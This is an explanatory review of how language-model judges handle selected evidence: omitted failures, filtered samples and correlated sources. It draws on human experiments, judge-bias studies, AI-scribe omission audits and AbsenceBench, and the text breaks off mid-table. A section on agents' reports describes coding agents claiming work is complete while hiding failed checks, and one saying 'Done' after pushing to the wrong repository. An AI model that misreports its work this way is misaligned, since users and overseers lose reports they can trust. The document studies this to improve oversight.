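# Language-model judges and selected evidence: omissions, filtered samples and repeated sources

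## Naive receivers and language-model judges

A language-model judge is a language model used to score, compare, check or accept another system's output. Developers use such judges because modern systems produce far more text than people can read. Much of what a judge reads comes from the system it is judging, such as an agent's account of its own work or the sources a model chose to cite. That system can mislead by leaving things out even when every sentence it writes is true. Economists and psychologists have long studied how people handle such evidence, and language models can be compared with the people in their experiments.

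Suppose a coding agent has to fix a program that fails intermittently. It makes a fix and runs the tests twenty times, and five runs pass while fifteen fail. The agent then writes a report that lists the five passing runs, with genuine logs and times, omits the fifteen failures, and concludes that the fix works. A second model grades the report.

In economics, the agent is called the *sender* because it chooses what evidence to show, and the grading model is called the *receiver* because it forms a belief from that evidence. The grading model is also the judge, since it has to turn its belief into a verdict. The five logs are *selected evidence*, which means true items that the sender shows because of their content while withholding others. Selection does not require an intention to deceive, since a script that saves only the logs of passing runs would leave the grader with the same five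 files.

The grader goes wrong if it reads the report as though the agent had run the tests five times. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, give this mistake an exact form. In their model a sender runs one experiment in public and may then run up to *t* more in private, disclosing whichever of the private outcomes it likes. Only the sender knows *t*. The receiver sees *h*, the list of disclosed experiments with their outcomes, and has to form a belief about the state of the world θ (here, whether the repair works). The receiver's *naive belief* at *h* is the belief it would hold about θ if it assumed that the sender had disclosed the outcome of every experiment it ran. The outcomes are independent of one another once θ is fixed, so the naive belief is Bayes' rule applied to the visible items alone:

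naive belief in θ ∝ prior probability of θ × P(s₁ | θ) × P(s₂ | θ) × … × P(sₖ | θ)

where s₁ to sₖ are the disclosed outcomes. Nothing on the right-hand side refers to the sender. The naive belief stays the same whatever strategy the sender follows, whereas a receiver who suspects concealment will believe something else. *Naive inference* means forming the naive belief when the sender may have been selecting. A close relative, which leads to much the same estimate, is to grant that other runs exist and to treat the five as a random sample of them.

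Naive inference is correct when the receiver knows the largest number of experiments the sender could have run and the sender discloses that many outcomes, because the sender then has nothing left to hide. For example, a grader that knows the agent had time for only five runs can treat five logs as the complete record. If the receiver does not know the maximum, naive inference can be wrong.

Dai and colleagues illustrate this with a receiver who has three possible actions, 0, 2 and 3, and a sender who wants the highest one. The receiver chooses 0 if the probability of the good state is below one third, 3 if it is above two thirds, and 2 in between. Suppose the public experiment leaves that probability at one half. The sender can then run a private experiment that reveals the state and disclose the outcome only if it is good. This raises the action from 2 to 3 in the good state and, as long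 as the receiver suspects nothing, leaves it at 2 in the bad one. A receiver who foresees this has reason to distrust a sender who discloses nothing more. In settings like this, if the receiver is not naive and is uncertain enough about *t*, the sender ends up worse off in every equilibrium than if it could commit to running no further experiments. Dai and colleagues have drug trials in mind, where companies must register and report some studies but may run others afterwards. They cite a count of 4,209 trials that were due to report in 2018 and 2019, of which about 41 per cent did so within the one-year legal limit.

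### Four abilities

A grader that wants to avoid naive inference needs several abilities, and they come apart.

The grader first has to *notice an absence*. The report doesn't give the total number of runs or mention any failures. To notice this, the grader needs either an expectation of what a complete report would contain or an original to compare the report with.

*Inferring something from the absence* is a further step. The agent must have known how many runs it made, so the receiver can ask why it left the number out. The answer depends on what the sender knew and wanted. Economic theory predicts an extreme result, called *unraveling*. Suppose each sender's quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, which senders can prove at no cost but cannot lie about. Those with a 5 will disclose it. Silence then means 4 at best, so those with a 4 also disclose, to avoid being taken for something worse.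 The same reasoning continues down the scale until silence can only mean a 1. Sceptical receivers, who treat silence as bad news, thus force senders to reveal everything.

*Correcting for how a sample was chosen* needs no view of anybody's motives. Suppose the grader learns that the agent made twenty runs and kept the logs of those that passed. What remains is a problem in statistics, since five passes out of twenty support a very different estimate from five out of five. *Selection neglect* is the failure to correct a belief for the process that chose the sample. (Some machine-learning papers use the similar phrase "selection bias" for a model's preference for certain answer positions, which is unrelated.)

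*Discounting dependent sources* matters even when the sender hides nothing. If an agent reports five runs that started from the same random seed and cached files, they amount to something like one run reported five times. *Correlation neglect* means counting sources that share an origin as if they were independent.

Each ability draws on different information, so a judge may have one without the others. A grader can write "the report does not state how many runs failed" and still award full marks. Another may mark down every short report, which catches this agent but also penalizes an honest one that ran the tests only five times. A third may compute the pass rate correctly when given the total number of runs, but never request that total when it is missing. And a grader that handles hidden runs correctly may still count one run five times, because this error comes from failing to check where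 the items on the page came from, not from missing information.

A test of any single ability consequently says little about the rest. The laboratory evidence on people supports keeping them separate.

### The human benchmark

Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested unraveling in a very simple setting. A computer drew a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and showed it to the sender. The sender could report the number truthfully or stay silent, and the receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more the closer their guess was to the number, senders earned more the higher the guess, and both sides knew this. The instructions also made clear that a blank message meant the sender had chosen to stay silent. The main sessions had 324 participants, who each played 45 rounds.

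Senders disclosed about 95 per cent of their 4s and 5s and more than 80 per cent of their 3s. They disclosed only 44.5 per cent of their 2s, where the theory predicts all of them, and 11 per cent of their 1s. When a sender stayed silent, receivers who got no feedback guessed about 2.24 on average when roles were fixed and 2.28 when they rotated. Under full unraveling the correct guess would be 1, but these senders also withheld higher numbers, and their disclosure rates imply that the average withheld number was roughly 1.7. A receiver who read nothing into the silence would have guessed 3. Receivers' guesses were therefore well below 3 but still too high, which made hiding a 2 profitable.

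The screen showed every time that the number was missing, so these receivers cannot have failed to notice. According to their stated beliefs, they knew that hardly anyone discloses a 1 but underestimated how often people disclose a 2 or a 3, so they thought a hidden number was more likely to be a 2 or a 3 than it was. Many participants who seemed naive as receivers were shrewd enough as senders to hide a bad number, but evidently this did not teach them to suspect others of doing the same. When receivers learned the true number after every round, their average guess about an undisclosed number fell to 1.90, and play eventually converged on the theoretical prediction. Near the end, some groups saw summary figures on how often senders had disclosed each number, but these did not bring those who had played without feedback the rest of the way to that prediction.

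*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) reports an experiment without a strategic sender. Participants estimated the average of six numbers that a computer had drawn from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computerised source then showed them the remaining numbers that agreed with their guess, adding others if fewer than three agreed. Participants knew this rule and had to pass a quiz on it. In one task, they typically saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. Anyone who had guessed "above 100" could work out that the two missing numbers were below 100 and therefore worth 70 each on average. Including them brings the estimate down to 110. The mean answer was 109.8 in a control group that saw the same four numbers plus a 70 in place of each missing one, and 119.4 among participants who had to infer the missing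 numbers.

Enke placed every answer on a scale of neglect, where 0 is the Bayesian answer and 1 is the plain average of the visible numbers. Across all eight tasks, the hidden numbers raised neglect by 0.4 to 0.6. This average combines two groups of people. About half the participants followed a stable pattern, and 87 per cent of these were at exactly 0 or 1.

Why do people neglect the hidden numbers? They may not think of them, or they may think of them and not know how to make the correction. Three findings favour the first explanation:

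- A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers that the source did not show cut average neglect from 0.50 to 0.30, and the median from 0.50 to 0.10.
- Almost 80 per cent of participants gave the right answer when Enke asked them outright for the average of draws above 100, or below it.
- In a variant the source chose at random which numbers to show. There was then no selection to correct for, only missing numbers to fill in at their ordinary average of 100, and neglect was as common as before.

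The hint did not eliminate neglect, so some participants probably had trouble with the correction as well. Feedback on six earlier tasks made no difference, unlike in the disclosure game, but the two experiments differ in too many ways for the comparison to tell us much. Selection neglect also appears outside estimation tasks. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) found strong evidence of it in an investment game in which people learned from others' outcomes.

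The nearest equivalent for dependent sources is an experiment in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019). Four computers each produced an independent estimate of an unknown quantity. One group of participants saw all four estimates. The other saw computer A's estimate and three messages, each the average of A's estimate and one of the others. In one task the estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Both sets contain the same information, because anyone who knows A's estimate can work out the others from the averages, and the best estimate is 7.75 in both cases. Averaging the second group's four numbers directly gives 9.88. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second.

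Beliefs shifted in the predicted direction in nine of ten tasks. On a scale like Enke's, where 0 is the rational answer and 1 is full neglect, Enke and Zimmermann report a median of 0.68 with correlated messages and 0.05 with independent ones. When the stakes were tripled, participants spent longer on the problem, but the medians barely changed, at 0.65 and 0.02. The bias disappeared when the task was reduced to two computers and one averaged message. It returned when participants got three messages built from the same two estimates, although this required no extra arithmetic. The bias was markedly smaller among participants who alternated between correlated and independent tasks, which drew their attention to the difference.

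Nobody withheld information from the participants in this experiment. Enke and Zimmermann divide the task into noticing that one number counts several times, understanding that one can recover the original numbers, and doing the arithmetic. They attribute most of the difficulty to the first two steps. The participants could have done the calculation, but most of those who went wrong never set it up.

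Language models may not have the same strengths and weaknesses as people. A model could do well at arithmetic and at spotting repeated wording but poorly at guessing why a sender stayed silent, or the other way round. The human studies are useful mainly because experimenters can reuse their manipulations (a hint, a smaller problem, feedback after each answer) in prompts with little change.

### How judges are used, and their known biases

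Developers use language-model judges in a few standard formats. In single scoring, the judge reads one output and gives it a score, for example from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it reads two outputs and picks the better one. With a rubric, it checks whether the output meets each criterion on a list. The judge's score can also serve as a reward signal in training, which is the number the model is trained to increase. What the judge fails to notice then affects how the trained model behaves.

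The judging format affects how a judge handles selected evidence. When scoring a single output, the judge must rely on its own idea of a complete answer. Comparing two outputs may expose an omission if one contains what the other lacks, but not if both agents have hidden their failed runs. A rubric that requires the total number of runs directs the judge to check for missing ones, while a report that omits failed runs will pass if the rubric covers only whether the listed runs passed.

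Research on judges has concentrated on other faults. Judges with *position bias* tend to favour whichever answer comes first, or last. Those with *length bias*, or verbosity bias, tend to favour the longer answer whatever its quality, and those with *self-preference* tend to favour text they wrote themselves. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured the first two in 21 judges from nine providers. They collected about 541,000 judgements in March and April 2026 on three public test sets. MT-Bench contains pairs of answers between which human experts had chosen, JudgeBench has items with objectively correct verdicts, and RewardBench pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one.

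Position bias was measured by showing each pair of answers in both orders and taking the distance between 0.5 and the share of wins for the answer shown first. Length bias was measured as the correlation between the difference in the answers' lengths and the verdict. The table gives both measures for six of the judges, along with Cohen's κ on JudgeBench, which measures agreement with the correct verdicts (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

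| Judge | Provider | Position bias | Length bias | κ on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 0.002 | 0.0025 | 0.603 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 0.004 | 0.0032 | 0.875 |
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI | 0.047 | 0.0103 | 0.325 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 0.083 | 0.0018 | 0.606 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 0.125 | 0.0009 | 0.578 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Alibaba | 0.192 | 0.0011 | 0.289 |

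These six span the whole range of position bias in the study. A value of 0.192 means that one of the two positions wins about 69 per cent of the time over a set of pairs in which neither should have an advantage. Newer models do not always have less position bias. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, has more than GPT-4o-mini, from 2024. Length bias stayed below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Norman and colleagues conclude that length bias has become less of a practical concern, but they limit this claim to the single comparison template they used. Earlier studies measured the effect of length in other ways, so it is hard to say how much it has declined.

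Norman and colleagues give no figure for self-preference in their study, but they cite a 2024 paper by Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng, which reported that language-model evaluators recognise and favour their own output.

Rankings of judges do not carry over from one test set to another. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. The usual measure of quality, the share of verdicts that match the human label, also overstates how good a judge is. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 84.9 per cent of the human verdicts on MT-Bench but had a κ of only 0.511, and for every judge κ was between 34 and 41 points below the match rate. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, but that can hardly explain all of it. At the chance agreement of one third that they assume, a match rate of 0.849 would correspond to a κ of about 0.77. Much of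 the remaining gap probably arises because the match rate leaves out the items that people had called a tie.

They also switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so their figures may not apply to a judge that reasons before answering. The study does not cover models released after April 2026.

Qwen 3 8B had the worst position bias of the 21 judges, yet its reliability was near-perfect, at 0.992 on a scale where 1 means it gave the same answers every time it was asked about the same items. A naive grader would look just as reliable. It could give the same favourable verdict every time it saw the five passing runs, in any order, because neither repeating the question nor shuffling the logs reveals the fifteen failures. A test for naive inference has to vary what was left out, which the standard checks don't do because they only rearrange what the judge sees.

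## What the judge is shown

A grader that sees only a report of five passing runs cannot tell, however skilled it is, whether the agent left out failing runs. An honest agent that ran the tests five times and passed each time could have written the same report word for word. Because the grader receives identical input in both cases, it has to give both the same verdict, and one of those verdicts will be wrong.

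Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, give the condition that a judge's input has to meet. Let w stand for everything that an output y had to respect, such as the user's instructions and the source documents. Let a(y, w) be the correct verdict on y, and h(w) the part of w that reaches the judge. The input is adequate if, for every output y,

h(w) = h(w′) implies a(y, w) = a(y, w′)

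Two situations that deserve different verdicts must look different to the judge. If the judge is shown the same input for both, no amount of reasoning will let it tell them apart. The judge doesn't need to see everything, since many differences between situations never affect a verdict.

What a judge can conclude about an omission depends on how likely its input would have been if nothing were missing. An omission is *visible* if the judge could not have received this input unless something was missing. The judge can only *suspect* an omission if the input could occur with nothing missing but is more likely when something is. An omission is *undetectable* if the input is equally likely either way, and *undetected* if the input contained a sign of it that the judge overlooked. A better model or prompt may help the judge notice such a sign, but finding an undetectable omission requires different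 input.

### One report under four inputs

Suppose the user had asked the agent to fix the intermittent failure, run the tests twenty times, and say whether the fix slows the program down. The bug ticket, which the agent had read, records the failure on Linux and Windows. The agent tested only on Linux. It also deleted a folder that belonged to another project. Its report lists the five passing runs. It doesn't mention the fifteen failures, the effect on speed, Windows or the deleted folder. In the table, each row adds an input to those in the row above.

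| The judge sees | Visible | Open to suspicion | Undetectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report alone | The lack of a total number of runs | Further runs that failed | The gaps on speed and Windows; the deleted folder |
| … and the user's request | The gap on speed; fifteen of the twenty requested runs | That those fifteen runs failed | The gap on Windows; the deleted folder |
| … and the source documents | The gap on Windows | That the fifteen runs failed | The deleted folder |
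| … and the full record of the agent's actions | The fifteen failures; the deleted folder | Faults that the tests do not cover | Actions missing from the record |

The judge can use the request and the ticket to work out what a complete report should cover, but only the record shows what the agent did. Without the record, the judge has to guess whether the report hides failures, unless the format lets it ask for the missing logs.

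Each of these inputs can be incomplete. The latest request, for example, seldom covers everything the user wants. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), coding agents handle a series of requests on the same code. In 38.5 per cent of first failures, the agent's code passed every test of the new request but broke something that had worked before. A grader with only the new tests would have accepted this code.

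The record can also miss failures, either because a script saved only the passing logs or because the agent never ran the test that matters. *FeatureArc* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents extend a program in stages. Of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing, only 52.7 per cent also passed the benchmark's hidden tests.

### Withholding material from the judge

Kumar and colleagues, who work at a company called Hosho, measured what a judge loses when it lacks an input. They gave the same judge the same outputs with and without the material that those outputs had to respect, on seven public datasets. The withheld material was:

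- the retrieved passages behind a system's answers (RAGTruth)
- the article behind a news summary (FRANK)
- the document behind a single claim (LLM-AggreFact)
- the background knowledge for answers, dialogues and summaries (HaluEval)
- the original sentence of a translation (WMT-MQM)
- the instruction itself (IFEval, whose prompts set requirements that a program can check, such as a word count)
- the problem statement (GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems)

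One example is close to a pure omission. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them. This reply would read the same whether or not the passages contained a price, and a judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also had the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

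Access to the source document mattered more than the choice of judge. On 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Balanced accuracy averages the share of faulty items the judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, so 0.5 is chance. The most expensive judge costs 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but without the document the three scores differed by at most 0.022.

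A judge that isn't shown the source tends to flag too much. On the news summaries, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 93 per cent of the faulty sentences without the article, but also 80 per cent of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84 per cent of the faulty sentences and 31 per cent of the correct ones. On RAGTruth, the benefit of showing the judge the source passages depends on what counts as finding an error. When a small model decided whether the judge had identified the marked error, the passages raised the share of errors found from 65 to 91 per cent. When the judge only had to quote the right text as faulty, it scored 95 per cent without the passages, because it quoted so much of each answer, and the passages brought no gain.

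Giving the judge the source does not always help. On HaluEval's long-document summaries, it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. The judge had the evidence in its input but apparently could not use it. For translations out of English, adding the original sentence made detection worse by 7 to 11 points.

Human annotators had marked errors of every kind in these datasets, so the figures do not isolate omissions. The study comes closest to doing so when it splits 166 RAGTruth answers by whether the question demands a complete list. Without the passages, the judge found 53 per cent of the marked errors in answers to questions that demand a complete list and 71 per cent in answers to the other questions. Seeing the passages helped the judge more on the complete-list questions, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.052).

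On the same 166 answers, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11 per cent of the text. The judge kept 98 per cent of the recall it had with the full source, but its false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. Filtering the source this way is risky when the judge has to find omissions. The method selects sentences by their closeness to the claims in the output, and a fact that the output leaves out has no matching claim. The filter could therefore remove that fact from what the judge sees, leaving the judge unable to detect the omission.

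Material that resembles the source is a poor substitute for it. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a correct reference summary along with the news article, it flagged 70 per cent of correct sentences, compared with 31 per cent without the reference. They suggest that the judge treated anything missing from the reference as unsupported, although two good summaries of an article may select different facts. A reference did help on questions with a single right answer.

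### Acting on an uninformed judge's reports

In a second experiment, the model that had written the output received the judge's report and revised its work. An automatic checker, not a judge, scored the revision. One control group received only an instruction to revise, and another received a correct report from the checker. The table gives the scores after one round with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

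| Feedback | IFEval: requirements met | HaluEval questions: answers correct | GSM8K: solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Correct report from the checker | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, the uninformed judge's reports were worse than no report. Models fixed about as many unmet requirements with the reports as without them (90 compared with 98), but they broke 331 requirements that they had already met, compared with 56 without the reports. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331, and other edits broke the rest as side effects. Over three rounds on a subset of 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell each time, from 85.1 per cent to 73.1, then 70.6, then 68.3.

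These IFEval results come from the study's strictest condition, in which the judge saw a response without the instruction that had prompted it. On GSM8K, the judge likewise saw a worked solution without the problem. Deployed judges normally see at least the user's prompt, so Kumar and colleagues also tried a milder version on IFEval. The judge saw the user's request but not its requirements on format, length and wording, as though those were in a separate system prompt. The share of requirements met still fell by 8.0 points. On HaluEval, where the judge saw the question and lacked only the background knowledge, accuracy fell by 3.7 points. A bare instruction to revise lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, so the reports themselves may explain little of that drop.

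The benefit of an informed judge depended on which model was the judge. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini, its informed reports improved results on all three tasks, by 7.1, 15.7 and 5.7 points, and its uninformed reports lowered results on all three. Showing the judge part of the instruction was also enough to avoid the decline. In a separate run on the IFEval subset, requirements met fell by 12.0 points when the judge was shown none of them, rose by 4.2 when it was shown 63 per cent and rose by 4.8 when it was shown all.

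No person checked the matching of complaints to marked errors, but the revision results don't depend on it. The study's results did not support much of the theory behind it. Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 predictions in advance and tested 81, of which 32 met the standard they had set. The predictions that held were mostly qualitative, among them that judges do better with the material than without it, that acting on an uninformed judge's reports does harm, and that a reference summary cannot replace the article.

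### Summaries that leave things out

A judge's only information about the source is often a summary written by another model. This summary is selected evidence because it contains only what that model kept.

Some of the best measurements of omissions come from medicine, where AI scribes listen to consultations and draft the clinical notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) had physicians at the University of California, Davis, rate 356 notes from their own consultations in July and August 2024. The physicians found an omission in 64 notes (18 per cent), invented content in 41 and real but misplaced information in 33. They counted anything they would have included themselves as an omission if the note left it out. Most omissions were minor, but in seven notes they carried a risk of serious harm.

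Other audits report much higher percentages because they give omissions as a share of all errors. In *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (2024), the model wrote three notes for each of 14 cases, and omissions made up 86.3 per cent of the errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three published audits in which this share ranges from 54 to 86.3 per cent. In the Davis notes, omissions were 64 of 142 errors, or 45 per cent. Neither kind of percentage gives the chance that a particular fact will be missing, because that would require a count of all the facts that belonged in the notes.

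*One note in three* (2026), a companion study by the same team, tested three commercial scribes on 142 consultations. Of the 565 notes, 31.3 per cent contained at least one verified failure, which could be an omission, an addition or an alteration. The largest group of failures was missing or wrong allergy and medication information. A judge with the transcript could in principle find every omission in such notes, but Fox and colleagues report that judges mostly fail to, as a later section describes.

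Omissions are sometimes a minority of errors. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe with video access got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong when documenting simulated medication histories, and 10 of those errors were omissions. A medication history consists largely of fixed fields, such as the drug's name and strength, which may leave a scribe less room to choose what to record.

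Negative findings are especially easy to lose. *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews* describes a patient who said he had never had psychotherapy or inpatient treatment. The human report included both facts, but the AI report omitted or fragmented them. When a note leaves out such facts, someone who reads only the note cannot tell whether the patient said no, the clinician never asked, or the patient said yes and the scribe omitted it.

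Scientific summaries can lose qualifiers. If a trial found that a drug helped men over sixty for six weeks, a summary may say only that the drug helps. That claim is broader than the evidence, and nothing in the sentence shows that something was left out. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models made broader claims than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, but the study tested no models from after early 2025.

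### Agents' reports on their own work

Some real coding agents behave like the imagined one. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine recent models on 69 software projects, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps on one codebase. Every step was graded with tests that were mostly hidden from the agent. A language model then classified 2,157 of the agents' final reports without knowing the test results. In 52 per cent of failed steps, the agent reported the work as complete and named no failing check or missing requirement. In another 26 per cent it named specific problems, and in 19 per cent it left no final report.

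A clean report, in which the agent claimed completion without reservation, was therefore weak evidence of success. Across all models, 65 per cent of steps failed, compared with 57 per cent of steps that had a clean report. How much a judge should trust a clean report depends on which model wrote it. For Claude Opus 5.5, the failure rate fell from 43 to 26 per cent when the report was clean, while for Grok 4.7 there was almost no difference (86 against 82 per cent).

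Zeng and colleagues do not show that the agents knew of the failures missing from their reports. Some agents had evidence of the failures. In one session, Claude Fable 5.1's own type checker flagged eleven methods, which the agent judged acceptable. Other agents misread the specification and wrote tests that agreed with the misreading. A judge with the full record could find the eleven warnings, but when an agent had misread the specification, the judge would see passing tests and would have to compare the code with the specification to find the failure.

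*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines reports from real conversations between developers and agents. Of 435 reports, 162 (37 per cent) contained at least one false or unsupported claim about the work. Such claims overlap with omissions, but the figure is not an omission rate. In a separate collection of 339 faulty claims that agents had admitted to after users objected, the most common type was overstated completeness, at 32 per cent. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and wrote "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user cared about was unchanged.

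Results are more favourable on simpler tasks. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 agent configurations in small code repositories, each with a shortcut that would make the job look finished. In 12 runs each, most configurations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, while Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice. The tasks in *Multi-step SWE* allow hours per step, so an agent has far more to get wrong and to leave out.

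### What a second reader inherits

A model that reads only another model's summary sees only the evidence that model selected. Suppose an agent tests a fix twenty times and reports only the five runs that passed. A good fix passes 95 per cent of runs and a bad one passes 25 per cent. A reader who treats the five passes as the full results will calculate that they favour a good fix by 0.95⁵ / 0.25⁵, or about 790 to 1. All twenty runs together favour a bad fix by more than 500 trillion to 1. If a second model turns the report into a recommendation and a third acts on it, both start from the 790-to-1 figure. They can allow for the first agent's choice of runs, but they cannot recover the missing results.

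*Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* reports a small test of whether errors in a source carry over into notes written from it. An interpreter made 20 errors in simulated consultations between patients and clinicians, and two commercial scribes wrote notes. Facts that the interpreter left out were also missing from the first scribe's notes in 6 of 9 cases and from the second's in 7 of 9. Errors in interpreting the patient's words carried over in 8 of 10 cases for the first scribe and all 10 for the second, but errors in interpreting the clinician's words carried over in only 3 of 10 and 2 of 10. The most likely explanation is that the scribes could use the clinician's original words but had to rely on the interpreter for the patient's.

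A judge may overlook what is in the original record even when it has access to it. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra both the agents' reports and the records of the work behind them. It caught 60 per cent of the unfaithful claims when simply asked whether it could find any, and 87 per cent, with fewer false alarms, when told to check each claim against the record using a list of common faults.

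## Finding deleted content with the original at hand

Even with the full record, a judge may fail to notice that something is missing, or may notice and decide that the gap doesn't matter. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested only whether models notice a gap. It gave language models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, and asked them to list the missing lines. The task doesn't require interpreting motives or judging importance, and a simple file-comparison program would get every item right.

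### The test and its scoring

The benchmark has 4,302 items in three domains:

- Poems from a Project Gutenberg collection, cut to between 100 and 1,000 lines.
- Sequences of numbers, one to a line, in ascending, descending or random order.
- Code changes that programmers had proposed on GitHub. Here Fu and colleagues deleted only lines that the change adds or removes, and only if the line occurs once in the change.

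The prompt for the poems describes the copy as a student's recitation and asks which lines the student missed. The average input, including both versions, is about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is short for these models.

A program checks the answer for each missing line, word for word, and computes an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Suppose a poem has 100 lines and the copy lacks 10 of them. A model that lists eight lines, seven of them correctly, has 7 hits, 1 false alarm and 3 misses, so it scores 14/18, or 78 per cent. A model that copies out the whole original finds all 10 missing lines but also lists the 90 that aren't missing, so it scores 20/110, or 18 per cent. If the test counted only the share of missing lines found, copying everything would score 100 per cent.

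Micro-F1 adds up hits, false alarms and misses over all documents before applying the F1 formula. If the same model then gets a short code change with two missing lines, finds neither and lists two wrong ones, the combined counts are 7 hits, 3 false alarms and 5 misses. Micro-F1 is then 64 per cent, while the plain average of the two documents' scores is 39 per cent. Long documents with many missing lines therefore dominate a micro-F1 score.

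### Scores in mid-2025

Fu and colleagues tested 14 models, two of them both with and without built-in reasoning. The table shows micro-F1 in per cent for some of these models. The last column is the unweighted average across the three domains.

| Model | Code changes | Poems | Numbers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 30.9 | 87.3 | 95.4 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 40.0 | 72.7 | 96.0 | 69.6 |
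| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.7 | 73.5 | 91.4 | 66.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.2 | 79.3 | 85.2 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.2 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 39.4 | 38.4 | 48.1 | 42.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 23.1 | 38.7 | 29.5 | 30.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 17.3 | 4.9 | 21.9 | 14.7 |

The best average was 71.2 per cent, and no model scored above 40.0 on code changes. Mixtral scored lower on the poems than it would have by copying them out in full. GPT-4o nearly matched the best model on code but scored far below that model on poems and numbers, so code seems to be hard for a different reason.

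Reasoning raised the average by 7.6 points for Gemini and 2.7 for Claude, but it did not help Claude on the poems. It used about 8,000 extra tokens per item, more than the whole input. Fu and colleagues suggest that the models may be rewriting the original as they reason, to see where the copy differs from it.

The same models are far better at finding additions than deletions. Fu and colleagues tested three of them (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick) by inserting about as many lines from the Harry Potter books as they had previously deleted. All three scored around 99.5 per cent on the poems and at least 86.2 per cent on the code changes. But a line about Hogwarts stands out in a code change, so a model could find it without consulting the original. *The Text Uncanny Valley* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with AbsenceBench, removed this shortcut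 by inserting invented lines that suited the document. The three models it concentrated on (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku) still scored near the maximum on code changes, so conspicuous insertions don't fully explain the gap between additions and deletions.

Fu and colleagues also varied the share of deleted lines between zero and one half, and found that scores were worse when fewer lines were missing. They suspect that a high deletion rate produces longer runs of consecutive missing lines, which a model can copy out until it reaches a line that is still there. In *No More Free Lunch*, Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on a similar task, and they also describe scattered single deletions as hard and large gaps as easy.

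However, the scoring formula, F1, could explain part of the pattern. A model that always finds 80 per cent of the missing lines and wrongly lists 10 per cent of the lines still present would score 59 per cent on a 100-line poem with 10 lines missing and 84 per cent with 50 missing, although it is equally good at the task in both cases. A lower F1 when fewer lines are missing therefore does not by itself establish that rare omissions are harder to notice.

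### Nothing to attend to

Fu and colleagues propose that the difficulty comes from attention, the mechanism by which a transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) draws on earlier parts of its input. Each token has a *key*, a list of numbers that describes the information available from it. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token's *query* with the earlier keys and draws most on the tokens whose keys match best. An inserted line adds tokens with keys of their own, but a deleted line leaves no token in the copy whose key could mark the omission.

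To test this, they put a marker in the copy wherever they had deleted a line. They tried two markers, the phrase "missing line" in angle brackets and a row of ten underscores. The table shows micro-F1 without a marker and with the "missing line" marker.

| Model | Average, unmarked | Average, marked | Code, unmarked | Code, marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 83.3 | 35.7 | 64.9 |
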